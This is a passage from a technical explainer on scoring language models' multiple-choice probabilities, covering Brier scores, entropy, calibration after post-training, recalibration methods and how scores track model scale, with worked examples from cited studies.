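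A skill score near zero also means different things for different kinds of questions. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that even predictions that match the true probabilities of uncertain events can score about as badly as always predicting the average rate, when the true probabilities are close to that rate. For example, no one can expect to do better than predicting 50% for a fair coin toss. Questions with settled answers have no such limit, because anyone who knows the answer can get a Brier score of 0. A low skill score on those questions therefore reflects missing knowledge or poor calibration.

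### What dividing entropy by ln K does not equalise

Dividing the entropy by ln K fixes both ends of its scale, at 0 and 1. The result also has an exact meaning in terms of the KL divergence of the answer distribution from equal probabilities:

Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / (1/K)) = ln K − entropy = ln K × (1 − normalised entropy)

One minus the normalised entropy is the divergence from equal probabilities as a share of its maximum, which is ln K for K options. A normalised entropy of 0.50 therefore corresponds to a divergence of 0.69 with four options and 1.15 with ten.

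Between the two ends, the normalised entropy of the same pattern of uncertainty depends on K. The table gives it for a model split evenly between two options, and for one that puts 90% on one option and spreads the rest evenly over the others.

| Number of options | Even split between two options | 90% on one option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

A model that has narrowed a question down to two equally likely options thus appears more certain on a ten-option test than on a four-option one. In one sense it is, because it has ruled out eight options rather than two, but on either test it would still be wrong half the time if it had to choose.

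Implausible options can lower normalised entropy too. Suppose a test writer adds six absurd options to a four-option question, and the model gives them almost no probability. The normalised entropy of the distribution (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) then falls from 0.63 to 0.38, although the model is as unsure as before. Its Brier score stays at 0.135, and its skill score rises only from 0.82 to 0.85.

To compare results across questions with different numbers of options, evaluators can report the exponential of the plain entropy, which gives an effective number of options. This number is 2 when a model splits its probability evenly between two options, whether the question lists four or ten. Normalised entropy suits comparisons between models on the same questions, or between tests with the same number of options, K, where dividing by ln K does not change the ranking.

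In research on online advertising, "normalised entropy" instead means the mean log score of a model's click predictions divided by the entropy of the overall click rate. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), an influential paper, uses the term this way. If 2% of advertisements get a click, the entropy of that rate is 0.098, and a model with a mean log score of 0.085 has a "normalised entropy" of 0.87. Unlike the normalised entropy of an answer distribution, this ratio depends on the actual outcomes and can exceed 1, and a lower value always means better predictions.

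## Chat models on multiple-choice tests: calibration and discrimination

Companies train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This stage minimises the log score, a proper score, so it rewards calibrated probabilities. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. Post-training usually doesn't reward calibrated probabilities.

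Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt displayed lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, on the large task collection BIG Bench, and even on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the largest model chose too rarely. Across the BIG Bench tasks, accuracy and calibration error were not noticeably correlated.

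They also looked briefly at models trained with RLHF, which were badly calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a base model that was well calibrated until post-training made its calibration worse. Each of these comparisons covered one company's models, so neither could show whether calibration improves as chat models become more capable.

### Fifteen chat models on five tests

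In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024; journal version 2025), Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh tested 15 chat models. Thirteen were open-weight models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, SOLAR and Yi families, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The questions came from ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, where the model must choose which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The researchers drew up to 6,000 questions from each test, 21,407 in all, and gave each question to every model in two wordings, both of which told the model to reply with only a letter and a full stop.

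The model always chose the most probable token when writing its reply. The researchers searched the reply for the first option letter and took that letter's probability as the confidence. They did not rescale the probabilities of the listed options to sum to one, so the confidence can be lower than the top-option probability. About 0.4% of replies contained no recognisable letter, and the researchers counted these as wrong answers with a confidence of zero.

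They measured calibration error as ECE with ten bins, each holding the same number of answers. They calculated it separately for each test and wording, then took the mean. The table shows eight of the 15 models, with all values in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4 | 7.8 | 52.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3 | 38.4 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 58.5 | 22.5 | 71.3 |
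| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5 | 22.1 | 75.6 |
| Yi 34B | 70.1 | 11.5 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78.4 | 22.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 9.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 16.7 | 84.2 |

Most models were clearly overconfident, with confidence above 95% on groups of answers that were right only about 60% of the time. More accurate models were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07), but they were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones (the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.81). Both patterns held with five worked examples added to the prompt.

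Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, has the lowest calibration error because its confidence is also low. Its probabilities are well calibrated but of little use. The two 70B Llama models have similar accuracy and AUROC, but the newer one has less than half the calibration error. Something other than general ability must explain that difference, perhaps a change in post-training.

GPT-4o is a partial exception to the overconfidence. Its calibration error was 16.7% and its error rate was 13.4%. A model's average overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 100%, so some of GPT-4o's calibration error must be underconfidence. Probability on tokens other than the option letters may have contributed to this underconfidence, since the researchers did not rescale the option probabilities to sum to 100%.

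AUROC should rise with accuracy even if models do not get any better at recognising their own uncertainty. A weak model gets many answers right by luck, and no measure of confidence can separate lucky guesses from wrong ones. If a model knows the answers to 20% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it gets 40% right, half of them by luck. Even if its confidence perfectly separates known answers from guesses, its AUROC is only 0.75. A model that knows 80% of the answers can reach 0.97.

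The same reasoning applies to WinoGrande, where the average AUROC was only 57.9%, compared with 67.8% on HellaSwag. Accuracy was similar on the two tests, at 59.3% and 58.3%, but WinoGrande has two options and HellaSwag has four, so WinoGrande's accuracy is much closer to chance. If every answer is either reliably correct or a random guess, these accuracies limit AUROC to about 66% on WinoGrande and 88% on HellaSwag. Plaut and colleagues point to the similar accuracies and suggest a different explanation, that WinoGrande's questions are deliberately tricky.

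Luck does not fully explain the differences in AUROC, however, because Yi 34B and GPT-3.5 Turbo have similar accuracy but AUROCs 12 points apart. The correlations also come from only 15 models. Six of these are Llama models from three generations, so the correlations are weaker evidence about future models than correlations from 15 unrelated models would be.

### Declining to answer

Discrimination has a direct practical use, because a model that separates right answers from wrong ones can decline to give the doubtful ones. Plaut and colleagues tested this by awarding 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −c for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right expects p − c(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer when

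p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold for answering is 1/2 if a wrong answer loses one point and 2/3 if it loses two. These thresholds work only for calibrated models. An overconfident model's probabilities would exceed them on nearly every question, so it would hardly ever decline to answer. The researchers therefore chose the threshold that scored best for each model on 20 questions with known answers, then applied it to the remaining questions.

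The table gives the results when a wrong answer costs two points, per 100 questions.

| Model | Score when always answering | Score with a threshold | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | −111.8 | −5.7 | 89.9% |
| Yi 34B | 10.2 | 14.2 | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.5 | 27.9 | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.9 | 61.4 | 2.2% |

Falcon 7B's huge gain is unimpressive, because it could have scored zero by declining every question. Yi 34B is slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo and has half the calibration error, but GPT-3.5 Turbo ends up with twice the score because its confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. When a wrong answer lost only one point, most of the stronger models gained little or nothing from declining questions, because doing so also gave up right answers.

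### How the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination

Plaut and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination separately. The Brier score depends on both, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into parts. For example, if answers are grouped by confidence, and a fraction a of the answers in the group with confidence c are right, then the mean chosen-answer Brier score in that group is (c − a)² + a(1 − a), by the same algebra as in the proof that the Brier score is proper.

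Let w be each group's share of all answers and ā the overall accuracy. Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

Murphy called the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so despite its name it is best at zero. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and it lowers the score, so higher values are better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is highest when half the answers are right.

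Two hypothetical models are both right 70% of the time. The first has a confidence of 0.70 in every answer. The second has a confidence of 0.95 in half its answers, of which 90% are right, and 0.60 in the other half, of which 50% are right.

| | Always 0.70 | 0.95 or 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.006 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.040 |
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Chosen-answer Brier score | 0.210 | 0.176 |
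| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.075 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The second model's reliability is ½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.10² = 0.006, and its resolution is ½ × 0.20² + ½ × 0.20² = 0.040. It has the better Brier score even though it is overconfident in both halves and the first model is perfectly calibrated. Squaring shrinks its small calibration errors, so they raise its Brier score by much less than separating likely right answers from doubtful ones lowers it. A lower Brier score therefore need not mean better calibration, even between models with the same accuracy.

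When models differ in accuracy, the uncertainty term complicates the comparison further, because it is also low for models that are usually wrong. This is why guessing among ten options gets a chosen-answer Brier score of only 0.09. Similarly, when Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own attempts at programming problems, Brier scores did not improve with model size, because the small models' programs almost always failed and so were easy to judge.

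The full Brier score avoids this problem. Treat the probability of every option as a separate forecast, so that a test with K options per question has K forecasts per question, exactly one of which concerns the correct option. The base rate is then 1/K for every model. Uncertainty, added up over the options, is

K × (1/K)(1 − 1/K) = (K − 1)/K

The uncertainty term equals the Brier score of equal probabilities, whatever the model's accuracy. If all three terms are summed over the options, the Brier skill score is (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. It is positive when resolution, the gain from separating correct options from incorrect ones, exceeds reliability, the penalty for miscalibration.

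### The same models before and after post-training

Plaut and colleagues tested only chat models, because many base models would not reliably reply in the required format. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and chat versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. They read the probabilities of the four option letters directly, so the base models did not have to write a reply.

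The paper describes its Brier score as covering all four options, but the formula and the values match the version that scores only the chosen answer. The last column of the table is the chat model's uncertainty term, which is the Brier score it would have had if its confidence in every answer had equalled its overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | ECE, base → chat | Brier score, base → chat | Constant confidence |
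|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.171 → 0.201 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.123 → 0.143 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.171 → 0.246 | 0.197 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.114 → 0.143 | 0.140 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.197 → 0.416 | 0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.142 → 0.245 | 0.190 |

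Post-training made every model more accurate but worsened its Brier score. Four of the six chat models scored worse than they would have with constant confidence, although the difference is tiny for Qwen3 30B. In these four, miscalibration raised the Brier score by more than discrimination lowered it. All six base models scored better than they would have with the corresponding constant confidence.

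A chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, a format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. To test whether the template causes the overconfidence, the researchers also ran the post-trained models without it. Most of the increase in ECE came from post-training, which raised it by 0.13 on average even without the template. The template added another 0.03.

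The template had a larger effect on models' estimates of how likely a given answer was to be right. Average confidence was 0.16 to 0.27 higher when the same answer was presented as the model's own rather than the user's, depending on how the question was asked. Moving an answer to the user's turn can therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining.

The figures for Gemma 3 4B also show that post-training can sharply reduce entropy. With four options, normalised entropy is never lower than one minus the top-option probability. The base model's mean confidence was at most 0.56, the sum of its accuracy and ECE, so its mean normalised entropy was at least 0.44 if the probabilities were rescaled to the four letters. After post-training, the ECE and the Brier score were both about equal to the error rate of 0.42. A model gets these scores when it puts almost all its probability on one option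 every time, which means its entropy is close to zero. Accuracy rose somewhat, but not nearly enough to justify such a drop in entropy.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured entropy across the stages of post-training, but for free-text answers rather than lettered options. Mean entropy per token fell from 1.18 in the base model to 1.06 after training on example answers, then to 0.78 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

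Sampled answers to the same question also became more alike after post-training. For Qwen3-14B, all the sampled answers were essentially the same on 1.0% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after. On such questions, an evaluator who estimates entropy by counting answers gets zero, whether the repeated answer is right or wrong. The size of the effect depended on the training method. For one post-trained Llama model, Liu found that all the answers were essentially the same on only 0.5% of questions.

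### What recalibration can repair

An evaluator with some labelled questions can often correct overconfidence without retraining the model. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which sets the temperature to the value that gives the best log score on those questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their RLHF models on three tests. With two options, this temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86 and 0.95 to 0.76. The researchers cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

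Platt scaling is slightly more flexible. It works on the confidence in the chosen answer and fits two numbers, a slope s and a shift b:

new confidence = σ(s · ln(c / (1 − c)) + b)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. When b = 0, this is temperature scaling for two options, with T = 1/s.

In the worked example, the second model's confidences of 0.95 and 0.60 should be 0.90 and 0.50. Temperature scaling cannot turn 0.60 into 0.50, because it never moves a two-option probability all the way to one half. Platt scaling corrects both confidences with a slope of 0.87 and a shift of −0.35.

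| | Confidence in each half | ECE | Chosen-answer Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.176 |
| Best temperature, T = 1.4 | 0.89 and 0.57 | 0.041 | 0.173 |
| Platt scaling | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.170 |

Perfect recalibration improves this model's Brier score by only 0.006, because it removes the reliability term and leaves resolution unchanged. It cannot improve the score of the model that always has a confidence of 0.70. Recalibration could help Gemma 3 27B much more, since miscalibration accounts for at least 0.06 of its Brier score of 0.245.

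Neither Platt scaling nor temperature scaling changes the top-ranked option, so accuracy stays the same. Platt scaling with a positive slope also preserves the order of confidences across questions, so AUROC stays the same too. Temperature scaling preserves that order for two-option questions but not always for questions with more options. Suppose a model gives two options on one question probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, with almost nothing on the others, and gives the four options on another question 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.53 on the first question and 0.47 on the second, so the first answer now has the higher confidence. AUROC can therefore rise or fall a little, but the change comes from the other options' probabilities and adds no information about which answers are right.

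Both methods also apply one correction to every question. If a model is overconfident on one kind of question and not on another, the correction will be too weak for the first kind, too strong for the second, or both.

### Popular wrong options

Famous names are a source of this uneven overconfidence. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, took 12,210 questions from four existing tests and varied how well known the wrong options were, as measured by Wikipedia page views. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question. The researchers picked three of these at random for the baseline version and used the three most popular, all better known than the correct answer, for the "popular trap" version. They tested 22 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters.

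In one question, the correct answer was Marie de' Medici, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave its highest probability, 0.276, to the better-known Marguerite of Valois. An even split would have given each option 0.25, so even a weak attraction to a better-known name can change the answer.

The paper reports entropy for four models, here divided by its maximum of 2 bits. The accuracies are for questions from MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts.

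| Model | Normalised entropy, baseline → trap | Accuracy, baseline → trap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 → 0.66 | 44.9% → 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.76 → 0.68 | 41.0% → 42.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 → 0.71 | 29.3% → 33.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.71 → 0.62 | 31.2% → 31.1% |

Popular wrong options lowered the entropy of all four models by 0.07 to 0.09. Some of Gemma's drop could reflect better answers, since its accuracy rose by four points. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite's entropy fell just as much with no gain in accuracy. In the trap version, it had the lowest entropy of the four models and the lowest accuracy, so low entropy doesn't prove that a model knows the answer.

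Some of the paper's more striking figures follow from its design. It reports a correlation of −0.89 between being right and choosing a popular option, but in the trap version every wrong option is more popular than the correct one, so any mistake counts as choosing a popular option. The models' choices among the wrong options are a better test of whether popularity matters. If it made no difference, about two-thirds of mistakes would fall on the two most popular of the three wrong options. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue, about 96% did, judging by the paper's figures.

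Lack of knowledge explains only some of the mistakes. The researchers first had five models answer the MuSiQue questions without options, and then gave them the trap version of the questions they had answered correctly. The models got only 52% of these right. In addition, 29% of the mistakes in the trap version were on questions that the same model answered correctly when the correct answer was the most popular option. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because pure guessing would produce about 25%.

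Larger commercial models also scored lower on the trap version of MuSiQue than on the baseline version. Accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Across the 22 models, average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option was obscure or famous, while accuracy fell from 45% for the most obscure choices to 3% for the most famous. The experiment exaggerates this fall because its questions were designed so that the most famous option was usually wrong. Even so, a single temperature could not correct the pattern, because a temperature high enough to fix the confidence in famous options would make the confidence in obscure ones far too low.

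Abdallah and colleagues built a correction that uses each option's popularity as well as the model's probabilities, and fitted it on a tenth of the questions. Because the correction lowers the probability of popular options, it can change the model's answer, which temperature and Platt scaling cannot do. It raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 45.5% to 67.0% on the trap version of MuSiQue, in which the correct answer is always the least popular option. Much of that gain probably comes from this test design. The average gain across eight models was 2.2 points when the correct answer was the most popular option.

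## Tracking progress with model scale: accuracy, Brier score and the probability of the correct option

Developers want to know how good a large model will be before they train it. They train smaller models, or save copies of one model during training (checkpoints), and measure how the scores change with scale. Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

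A score is useful for tracking progress if it improves steadily with model scale. Accuracy often stays near chance over a wide range of scales and then rises quickly, so researchers have looked for steadier measures based on the probabilities that models assign to the answer options.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scores

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they are right, a larger model could acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

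In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. Four models that get each token right with probability 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, independently of the other tokens, get the whole answer right 0.2%, 3%, 17% and 59% of the time. Their average number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5.

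Accuracy on multiple-choice questions has a similar threshold. For example, on a two-option question, four models of increasing size might give the correct option probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.48 and 0.52. The first three models get the question wrong and the fourth gets it right, but the Brier score improves gradually, from 0.98 to 0.72, 0.54 and 0.46.

The researchers tested their explanation on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they added more test problems, they found that even the small models had above-chance accuracy. Other researchers had labelled many abilities on BIG-Bench as emergent, and over 92% of these labels involved two scores, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match with a target text. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the researchers took tasks on which accuracy had jumped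 and found that the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead.

Although each question has a threshold, a test's average accuracy jumps only if many questions cross theirs at about the same model size. This is more likely in a narrow task whose questions are all about equally hard. If the questions cross at different sizes, the average rises smoothly.

### Improvement that stops at chance level

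A model's Brier score can fall smoothly without the model getting better at choosing answers. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested their checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. They compared the results with each checkpoint's training loss, which is its average log score on the training text.

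Performance improved from the beginning on eight benchmarks, but stayed near chance on the other four until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a collection of Chinese exam questions), and two versions of a set of mathematical word problems. Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and found the same threshold. The lettered format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because performance on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

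The Brier score fell before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for equal probabilities on four options. Du and colleagues illustrate this with two models that give the same probabilities for every question. One puts 100% on A, is right a quarter of the time, and has a mean Brier score of 1.5. The other gives each option 25% and scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither model has learned anything about the answers. In Murphy's decomposition, the second model has better reliability, but both have zero resolution.

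Du and colleagues read the LaMDA results in the same way. The four tasks had two, two, four and five options, and they suspect that the published Brier scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, chance level would be 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model would have beaten it. The scaling is a guess, though for two options the formula in Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 paper also implies a chance level of 0.25. If the guess is right, much of the smooth improvement came from models becoming less overconfident while still guessing. A plot of the Brier skill score would have shown this, because chance level is always zero on that scale.

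Although all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump in performance, some jumps are real changes in the model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small models trained to add numbers with different random seeds. Their results fell into two separate groups, one good and one bad, and the groups remained under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer.

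### From the log-probability to accuracy

In a later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) started from a measure that improves very predictably and followed it through each calculation that turns it into accuracy. They used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), with models of up to 13 billion parameters. Some series consisted of models of different sizes, and others of checkpoints from a single model.

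For each question, they calculated the correlation between a score and training compute across the models in a series. A rank correlation of 1 means that every increase in compute came with a better score on that question. They then counted the questions with a high correlation. The table shows the results for ARC Challenge. "Raw probability" means the probability of an option among everything the model could have written next.

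| Score for the question | How to obtain it | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the correct option's raw probability | Read it from the model | About 90% |
| Raw probability of the correct option | Take the exponential | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct option among the options | Divide by the total for all options | About 40% |
| Brier score | Compare the whole answer distribution with the correct answer | About 40% |
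| Accuracy | Check whether the correct option comes first | Lower still |

The first step, taking the exponential, cannot change a rank correlation because it keeps the models in the same order. Most of the drop in correlation comes at the next step, when the evaluator restricts the probabilities to the listed options. Other benchmarks showed similar patterns. The five scores were in the expected order in at least 82% of combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, for each of the three kinds of correlation the researchers used.

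The Brier score and accuracy are both calculated from the answer distribution, so neither can recover what the restriction to the answer options removed. The probability of the correct option, p, nearly determines the Brier score, so going from one to the other loses little information. With two options, the Brier score is exactly 2(1 − p)². With more options, the division of the remaining probability also matters, but less than it does for accuracy. The model's answer is certain to be right only if p is above 0.5. At p = 0.40 on a four-option question, the model is right if it spreads the remainder evenly and wrong if it puts it all on one option.

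Accuracy's correlation with compute also drops for an arithmetical reason. On a single question, accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so most models in a series are tied. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, the rank correlation is 0.58, even though no increase in compute made the result worse. If the four largest are right, it is 0.87. Some of the drop in the last row of the table therefore occurs because the score is coarse, and would occur even if the underlying progress were perfectly regular.

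### When the wrong options become more probable too

Restricting the probabilities to the answer options can reverse a trend. If a question has two options, a larger model might give the correct one twice the raw probability that a smaller model does, and the wrong one five times the raw probability. The correct option's raw probability then rises with scale, but its share of the two options' total falls.

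| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Raw probability of the wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total for both options | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Answer distribution (correct, wrong) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Answer | Right | Wrong |

The raw probability of the correct option is the total for all options multiplied by the correct option's share of that total. In logarithms this becomes a sum:

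−ln(raw probability) = −ln(total for all options) + log score of the answer distribution

In the example, the left-hand side improves by 0.69 as the model grows. The total improves by 1.10, but the log score of the answer distribution worsens by 0.41. The larger model is better at predicting the kind of text that could answer the question but worse at distinguishing between the two answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2024 that the raw probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute increases, but the relationship is loose. For the same raw probability on the correct option, the probability on the incorrect ones varied by many orders of magnitude. The researchers conclude that predicting accuracy or the Brier score would require predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They did not try to do this, and they already had the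 results for whole model families, so their correlations are not forecasts.

The size of this effect should depend on how the evaluator scores the options. Full answer texts usually have tiny raw probabilities, so their total can grow a lot. A model that has learned to reply with an option letter already puts nearly all its probability on the letters, so the restriction changes very little.

Whether the restriction removes useful information depends on the purpose. The total is a distraction when judging whether a model can choose the right answer. Du and colleagues make this objection to a study by Xia and colleagues, which found that the probability of correct options rose smoothly. In that study, incorrect options also became more probable during training, and the probabilities of correct and incorrect options began to diverge only near the end. The probability of the correct option can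 therefore rise steadily while the model still cannot distinguish it from the others.

The total helps predict which of several small models will do best after being scaled up. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. They checked how often a measure on the small models correctly predicted which of two collections would give the higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters, either on average over ten multiple-choice benchmarks or on each benchmark separately.

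At most small sizes, the raw probability of the correct option predicted the winner at least as well as accuracy did. The total raw probability of all the options, which doesn't depend on which one is correct, did too. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect a model's exposure to the subject in training. The probability restricted to the options behaved like accuracy. On some benchmarks, both gave poor predictions until the small models approached the target size. Once the small models' compute was within a factor of ten of the target's, both tended to predict better than the raw probabilities, whose predictions sometimes got worse.

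### The Oslo comparison of evaluation methods

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) found a similar change with scale. The University of Oslo group studied 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text. They tested 11 checkpoints of each model on a total of 80 tasks, and repeated the analysis on three larger multilingual models, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B.

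They judged each evaluation method by three properties:

- Scores should rise as training continues.
- The best model should be far above chance level, relative to the noise in its scores.
- The ranking of the models should stay stable from one checkpoint to the next.

They compared two measures by taking pairs of evaluation methods that differed only in the measure and counting how often each did better on these properties. Their "answer probability" is the probability of the correct option without restriction to the listed options, and their "conditional answer probability" is its probability among the listed options. The table also gives each measure an overall score from 0 to 1, based on how all the methods using it ranked on the three properties.

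| | 2B models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability: comparisons won | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy: comparisons won | 6% | 37% |
| Answer probability: overall score | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Conditional answer probability: overall score | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy: overall score | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The conditional answer probability falls between the other two at both scales, as expected from the chain of calculations above. This is weak confirmation, because the researchers tested this measure only on the Norwegian tasks, while the other two scores are averages over four languages.

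Among the larger models, accuracy won 53% of comparisons on rising steadily during training, up from 9%, while the answer probability fell from 92% to 44%. On stable rankings, the answer probability fell from 92% to 52%. Its remaining overall lead must therefore come almost entirely from the distance to chance level. That criterion favours it because Qian and colleagues set its chance level at zero, and a model can score well above zero while giving the wrong options higher probabilities. The 63% is thus poor evidence that the answer probability is still the better measure of progress in larger models. Qian and colleagues call the differences between scales indicative rather than conclusive, because they tested only three larger models.

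The choice of scoring method can change which training data looks best. For example, Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models by accuracy on full answer texts and then by the probability of the correct letter. The second ranking largely reversed the first, and the top model fell to last. The two methods also differed in how they rescaled and averaged the scores, so the change of measure may not be the only cause. The study doesn't show which ranking was right, because it has no independent measure of the models' quality. *DataDecide* is stronger on this point because it compares predictions with the results of models that the researchers trained.

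Qian and colleagues also tested several ways of putting different tasks on a common scale. One of them sets chance level to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

rescaled score = max(0, (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level))

Rescaling to chance level works like the Brier skill score, except that it replaces negative values with zero. An accuracy of 40% becomes 0.20 on a four-option task and 0 on a two-option task. For accuracy, rescaling to chance level and not rescaling both worked clearly better than two methods based on the spread of the models' scores. For the answer probability, the choice hardly mattered, because subtracting a chance level of zero changes nothing. Across all measures, rescaling to chance level had an overall score of 0.53 for the small models, compared with 0.52 without rescaling. Rescaling is therefore useful because it makes scores easier to interpret, since it did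 little to make them steadier.

The study did not test the Brier score. The Brier score is calculated from the answer distribution and tracks compute about as well as the conditional answer probability does, so its result would probably have been close to that measure's, between those for accuracy and the answer probability. Nobody has checked this on the Oslo models.

### Predicting the average score on a test

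A model's average score on a test can improve regularly with scale even if its progress on single questions is irregular. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that changes in the probability of wrong options do not simply cancel out in the average, because accuracy and the Brier score are not linear in those probabilities. Even so, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law described how the logarithm of accuracy changed with training compute on several popular benchmarks. It held for models with up to 17 billion parameters when the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed fixed. Predicting accuracy directly from compute also worked better than first predicting the loss and then converting it to accuracy, because errors in the two steps compounded.

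Others have had less success. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small models, and none chose training data more efficiently than ranking models of a single small size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of such extrapolations are reliable. The paper adds that methods based on the probability of the correct answer usually need a fixed list of options, which many of the hardest current tests lack.

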